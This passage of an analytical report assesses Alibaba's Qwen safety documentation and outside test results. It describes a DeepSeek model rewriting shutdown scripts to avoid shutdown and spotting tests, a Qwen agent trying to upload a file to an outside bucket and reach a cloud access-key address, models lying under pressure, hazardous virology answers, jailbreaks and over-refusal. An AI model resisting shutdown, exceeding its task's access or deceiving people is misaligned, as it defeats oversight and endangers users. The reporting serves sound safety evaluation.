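Small differences in the overall scores mean very little. If five reviewers graded a domain and one of them had given Alibaba a D+ instead of a D, its overall score would have risen by 0.01, which is the gap between Alibaba and Z.ai. Alibaba's fall from 0.98 to 0.87 is larger, but the panel gained a member and the index gained two indicators between the two editions, so the fall is weak evidence that Alibaba's practices got worse. The individual grades are confidential, so outsiders can't check how far the reviewers disagreed.

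The overall grade also covers much more than documents. Alibaba's best result, the C- for current harms, depends largely on how its models performed in other organisations' safety tests. The same domain covers military use, where the Future of Life Institute records US allegations that Alibaba supports the Chinese armed forces, along with Alibaba's denial. Under governance, reviewers cited retaliation against a sexual assault whistleblower. None of this helps a reader judge a Qwen model card, though it may be a good reason to think better or worse of the company. Alibaba's letter grades in the three domains closest to the documents (risk assessment, safety frameworks and information sharing) average about 0.6 if taken at face value, so the overall D- is, if anything, slightly too high for the documentation alone.

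Another worry is that the Future of Life Institute is an advocacy group that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, and some of its indicators reflect its own campaigns and concerns. One records whether a company has endorsed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it is safe. Another records whether the company answered the index's own survey, so Alibaba's silence could count against it twice, as missing evidence and as a failure to cooperate.

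The domain most open to this objection is existential safety, which covers plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. Without it, the letter grades in the other five domains average about 0.8 for Alibaba, still a D-, and 2.8 for Anthropic. The advocacy is a reason to be careful with the exact score, but it doesn't explain the gap between the companies or the blank entries on dangerous capabilities, which anyone can check against Alibaba's publications.

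Companies under different legal systems are harder to compare. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that American companies tend to make voluntary promises while Chinese companies work under standards and draft rules, and that it isn't obvious which are more likely to affect behaviour. It therefore gave reviewers a summary of the relevant Chinese rules in each domain. This can work in Alibaba's favour. On watermarking, for instance, the Institute credits the Chinese companies in its sheets because a national standard requires them to label AI-generated content. In its report, it attributes Alibaba's rating more to Chinese regulation than to leadership by the company.

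Still, neither rater could read Alibaba's unpublished filing with the Chinese regulator. This makes the scores unfair as a measure of how responsibly Alibaba behaves, because the company may do work it gets no credit for, but it matters much less when judging what a reader can learn about a Qwen model.

The choice of model is a more serious limitation for open weights. The evidence sheets treat Alibaba's frontier weights as protected because the Max models were closed at the time. They mention the open Qwen 3.5 and 3.6 models mainly to note that nothing prevents users from removing the safeguards. The F for risk assessment therefore applies to the documents for a closed model. The Stanford zeros partly fill this gap because they concern open weights, but they date from 2025 and cover only Qwen3. Neither rating covers Qwen3.8-Max or Alibaba's safety statement on Qwen4-Max.

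### Neither nationality nor openness explains the scores

Two Western companies, Mistral of France and xAI of the United States, scored below Alibaba in both the AI Safety Index and the Stanford index. Mistral came last in the AI Safety Index, below all three Chinese companies. xAI scored 0.65 in that index, which also put it below Z.ai. Wan and colleagues found, however, that American companies scored slightly higher than others on average, mostly because they published more about how people may use their models.

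In the AI Safety Index, the three companies that released their frontier weights (DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral) all got an F for risk assessment. Meta's history suggests a similar pattern. Stanford counted it among the open developers in 2025, when its score had halved in a year. By mid-2026 its flagship was Muse Spark, whose weights are closed, and Meta published detailed tests of that model for weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. One would hope for more thorough risk assessment from developers that release their weights, because they can't recall them.

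Alibaba's closed flagship also got an F, so keeping the weights private doesn't by itself produce better documents. IBM, whose flagship has open weights, scored 95 in the Stanford index. It missed only five points, so it must have earned at least seven of the twelve on which Alibaba scored zero. IBM may have earned some of those by disclosing that it does nothing in the area concerned, but that still informs its readers. Alibaba could disclose as much while keeping its open models open.

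## How Qwen models behave in outside safety tests

Outside testers have provided some of the safety information missing from Alibaba's documents. Recent large Qwen models refuse openly harmful requests about as reliably as the best Western models, but one of them seems to have answered almost all of a set of hazardous virology questions. There is much less evidence about the small models that people run at home.

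### Near-perfect scores on obvious harm

For its July 2026 index, the Future of Life Institute collected scores for Qwen3.6-max-preview, a closed model that runs on Alibaba's servers. On HELM Safety, a suite of five tests from Stanford, the model averaged 0.98 out of 1, the highest of the eight models with scores:

- HarmBench, which tests resistance to jailbreaks: 0.99
- SimpleSafetyTests, a set of plainly harmful requests: 1.00
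- AnthropicRedTeam, which contains people's attempts to provoke harmful answers: 0.99
- BBQ, which checks whether a model relies on social stereotypes: 0.94
- XSTest, which checks for both harmful answers and needless refusals: 0.97

A model that refused everything could do very well on the first three tests. XSTest guards against this with 450 prompts that, according to Stanford AIMS Lab's *XSTest* page, pair harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a computer process, with similar requests that are unsafe. Qwen's score of 0.97 on XSTest means it got its high average without refusing indiscriminately.

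Qwen's lead over GPT-5.5 (0.97) and Claude Opus 4.7 (0.96) is too small to be meaningful. Two other language models judged the answers in four of the five tests, and such judges can disagree widely, as they did in Alibaba's Qwen3Guard experiments. The HELM questions are also public, so Qwen's training data may include them. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models, keeps the questions in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* private to prevent this.

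AIR-Bench is broader, with 5,694 requests in 314 risk categories drawn from government regulations and company policies. The score is the share of requests that the model appropriately refused. Qwen3.6-max-preview scored 0.86, the same as Claude Opus 4.7. Its lowest category score was 0.78, on system and operational risks, which include cyberattacks. AIR-Bench contains no harmless requests, so a model can score well by being too cautious. Z.ai's GLM 5.1 had the best AIR-Bench score, 0.94, but the worst XSTest score, 0.46.

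### Hazardous virology and lying under pressure

The Future of Life Institute also reported results from a dashboard run by the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit. One item on the dashboard uses the Virology Capabilities Test, which has 322 multiple-choice questions on practical laboratory work. According to AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills*, 57 expert virologists helped develop the test. For the dashboard, experts selected the questions that a model should refuse because the answers could help someone misuse a virus. Qwen scored 99.5.

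Qwen scored 99.5 on the dashboard's virology item, which apparently means it answered nearly all the hazardous questions. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #66* explains that the item measures how useful a model is at answering dual-use biology questions, and that lower scores are safer. The arithmetic fits this explanation, because each model's overall average, where lower is also better, is the plain mean of its scores with the virology figure included. The Future of Life Institute describes the item as a refusal rate, which would make 99.5 an excellent result, but this almost certainly reverses the scale.

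| | Qwen3.6 Max | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GLM 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM Safety (higher is better) | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.87 | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| AIR-Bench (higher is better) | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.94 |
| Hazardous virology (lower is better) | 99.5 | 42.3 | 84.0 | 99.5 | 100 | 98.4 |
| MASK (lower is better) | 38.5 | 17.1 | 9.9 | 53.8 | 32.6 | 15.8 |

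Gemini 3.1 Pro got the same virology score as Qwen, and France's Mistral Large 3 got 100, so the result is not limited to Qwen or to Chinese developers. Of the eight models, only Claude Opus 4.7 and xAI's Grok 4.3 scored below 50.

A model can score 0.98 on one safety test and 99.5 on this one because the danger in these questions is much harder to spot. A request for help with fraud is obviously harmful, but a virology question may read like a message from a colleague whose experiment has failed, and only someone who knows the field would see how a criminal could use the answer. Training a model to refuse obviously harmful requests does not necessarily teach it to recognise dangerous virology questions.

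Results for GLM suggest the same split. GLM-5.1 led on AIR-Bench, but its successor, GLM-5.2, refused none of the offensive-cyber or dual-use biology tasks the nonprofit SaferAI gave it, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI couldn't finish the cyber test.

One argument for answering such questions is that most people who ask them are probably legitimate researchers. It is unclear from Alibaba's documents whether the company decided that helping them was worth the risk or never considered the matter. The score measures Qwen's willingness to answer, not its accuracy, so it cannot show whether the answers would have helped anyone.

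MASK tests whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure. For example, a model working as a press officer might know about a product recall and be instructed to deny it. That request doesn't resemble one for a bomb recipe, so good refusal training offers little protection. Qwen scored 38.5, fifth of the eight models, behind GPT-5.5, GLM 5.1, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

Qwen's overall average on the dashboard is 56.3, fifth of eight, but that rank is inflated. Qwen has no score on the sixth test, which measures how well AI agents withstand manipulation and on which several rivals did very badly. If that test is excluded for every model, Qwen drops to seventh, ahead of only Mistral.

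### The open models are a different matter

All of these scores are for a closed model. For open weights, the best comparison is an earlier AIR-Bench table from the Future of Life Institute (2025), which includes an updated version of the largest open Qwen3 model:

| Model | AIR-Bench, November 2025 |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.93 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.90 |
| Qwen3-235B (open weights) | 0.79 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.74 |
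| Llama 4 Maverick (open weights) | 0.71 |
| GLM-4.5-Air (open weights) | 0.55 |
| DeepSeek R1 (open weights) | 0.48 |
| Grok 4 | 0.40 |

Qwen3 did respectably, beating every other open model in the table and two closed American ones. It was weakest, at 0.61, on system and operational risks. Alibaba's technical report for Qwen3 has no refusal results, so outsiders supplied useful information that the developer had left out.

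Smaller models can do far worse. For *The Small Model Cliff* (2026), the security company F5 tested eight open Qwen3.5 models, from 0.8 billion to 397 billion parameters. The largest scored 92.37 on F5's security index, and the two smallest scored less than 2. F5 has a commercial reason to publicise weaknesses, but that is unlikely to explain a gap of more than 90 points. The gap is also consistent with Alibaba's own poor results for Qwen3-4B. A business that picks a small Qwen model because a large one did well on HELM could be making a serious mistake.

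Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, tracks model families over time. Its first monitoring report, summarised in *10 key insights from the frontier ai risk monitoring*, covered 15 developers in the third quarter of 2025. Qwen's risk index for cyberattacks and for biological and chemical weapons rose early in the preceding year and then fell, while the indices for GPT and Claude stayed low throughout. Only those two families consistently scored above 80 on a test covering 31 jailbreak methods. Open and closed models did about equally well on safety overall, but open models did worse in biology.

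That parity may not have lasted, at least for agents. *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) reports that open-weight models fared worst in a tracker of how models behave as autonomous agents.

Qwen models have also been tested in China. CAICT, a government research institute, published risk ratings for 15 models in July 2025, nine of them from Qwen, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. Only four of the 15 were rated low risk or better, so at least five Qwen models were rated worse. Most of the results in CAICT's later report are anonymous, so they can't help someone choose between two Qwen models.

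### Refusing danger and refusing politics

Political censorship can look like safety in a test that only counts refusals. *InfoOps Bench* (2026) tries to separate the two in 19 models from Chinese and Western developers. The researchers asked the models for content based on ordinary political claims and on claims critical of China that appear in mainstream Western reporting. A model that helps with the first set but refuses the second is probably filtering by topic rather than by harm. Ten models treated the two sets almost alike, with gaps below 10 points. The researchers concluded that censorship explained part of the results for two Chinese labs.

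A test that counts only refusals would miss Qwen3.5's censorship of sensitive Chinese political topics. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026) reports how often Qwen models refused questions on these topics and how strongly their answers steered the reader towards the government's position. Refusals rose from Qwen2.5 to Qwen3, then fell to zero in Qwen3.5. Steering rose with each generation and reached the top of the scale in Qwen3.5.

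In the same study, the open-weight Qwen3-8B censored its responses to 74 percent of a set of adversarial political prompts with no Alibaba server involved, so the steering is present in the downloaded model itself. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) suggests a mechanism, an internal feature in Qwen3 that it links to alignment with Chinese government positions. To measure the feature's effect, the researchers turned it up and down while the model answered 30 neutrally worded questions on subjects such as Tiananmen Square and Taiwan, and had Claude rate the answers.

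Chinese rules probably encourage this tendency. *Benchmarking LLM Compliance with China AI Generated Content Regulations* (2026) used 2,303 questions and found that Chinese models complied with China's content rules more often than foreign models did, partly by refusing ambiguous requests. The gap was smaller on commercial questions.

This bias does not make Qwen hostile to rights or democracy in general. EuroSafeAI's *Safe AI Certificate for Europe and Humanity* (2026) gave Qwen3 Coder Next 86 points out of 100 on human rights, democracy, historical accuracy and social harm. The scores are preliminary, but they placed it second among 14 models, between Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.2. The bias seems concentrated on subjects that are sensitive in China, and a general test may contain few of them.

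### Filters on the server and changes to the weights

Tests run through Alibaba's servers measure the model and the server's filters together. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) compares ten models, including Qwen3.8 Max, and counts a block by the platform's content review as a refusal. This is sensible for describing what a customer sees, but not for judging downloaded weights.

Guardrails can make a large difference to a model's safety test results. Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) covers a DeepSeek model with and without them. The guardrails improved its resistance to attacks by 18 to 47 points out of 100, depending on the type of risk. The model rewrote shutdown scripts to avoid being switched off in 40 percent of the relevant cases without guardrails and 12 percent with them. It often identified the scenario as a test, so Concordia AI advises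 caution with these figures. DeepSeek commissioned the work but had no say over the findings. Results with and without guardrails would also be very useful for Qwen3.8-Max, which exists in both hosted and downloadable versions.

Hosted models can also change after a test. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) found that the share of harmless biology questions one Anthropic model answered jumped from about 37 to 57 percent in early November. Downloaded weights stay the same, so tests of them go out of date more slowly.

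However, these results apply only to the models as released, before anyone fine-tunes them to remove their refusals. Refusal training leaves much of a model's knowledge in place, so removing the refusals can restore abilities they had hidden. On virology, the released models may already refuse very little.

A developer can test for this before release. In August 2025, OpenAI's *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* described training the company's open-weight model, gpt-oss, to be as capable as possible in biology and cyberattacks. Even then, the model did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model below the company's "High" threshold for biological risk. This gives readers an estimate of what a hostile user could achieve. Outsiders could run the same experiment on Qwen, but they would need computing power, specialist knowledge and a safe way to handle the result.

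### A behaviour too rare for benchmarks

In October 2026 the Canadian AI company Cohere reported that an open-weight model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, had tried to send a file to Beijing while working as an agent on a security benchmark (Constantin, 2026, *Cohere says Alibaba’s Qwen3.8 tried to upload a file to Beijing*). Its task was to write a rule for detecting malicious downloads. Instead it inspected the machine and tried to upload a test string to an Alibaba Cloud storage bucket. Just before this, it had written in its reasoning that it would use no tools. Cohere's sandbox blocked the upload, and when Cohere ran the same prompt again, the model wrote a correct rule.

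This happened in fewer than one call in 100,000. A test with as many prompts as AIR-Bench would have had less than a 6 percent chance of catching it. But a service that handles 10 million agent turns a week could produce up to 100 such calls in that time.

Cohere also gave the model the beginning of its own stray command and let it continue. In 23 to 36 percent of the continuations, the model tried to contact an address from which cloud servers fetch temporary access keys. Because Cohere supplied the start of the command, these percentages don't measure how often the model would do this in normal use.

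Cohere competes with Alibaba, and its *Concerning behavior from a popular open-weight AI model* is partly a warning to potential customers about rival models. But the finding is specific enough for others to check, and Cohere admits that it cannot tell whether the behaviour is left over from training or a deliberate way to call home. A leftover seems more likely, because a channel that opens so rarely and sends a test string would be a poor way to spy. Alibaba could look for the source in its training data, but outsiders have only the finished model.

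### Why tests after release come too late

SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) shows how early access lets outside testers check both a model and an updated version before release. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, got access to OpenAI's model on 26 October and delivered preliminary findings four days later. With the server's biological filters off, an early version had rarely refused requests for help evading screening. OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every such request. SecureBio finished its report on 13 November, and OpenAI released the model on 17 November.

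OpenAI could have made the same repair after release because the model is closed, though with some risk in the meantime. A later repair to Qwen3.8-27B would not have fixed the copies people had already downloaded.
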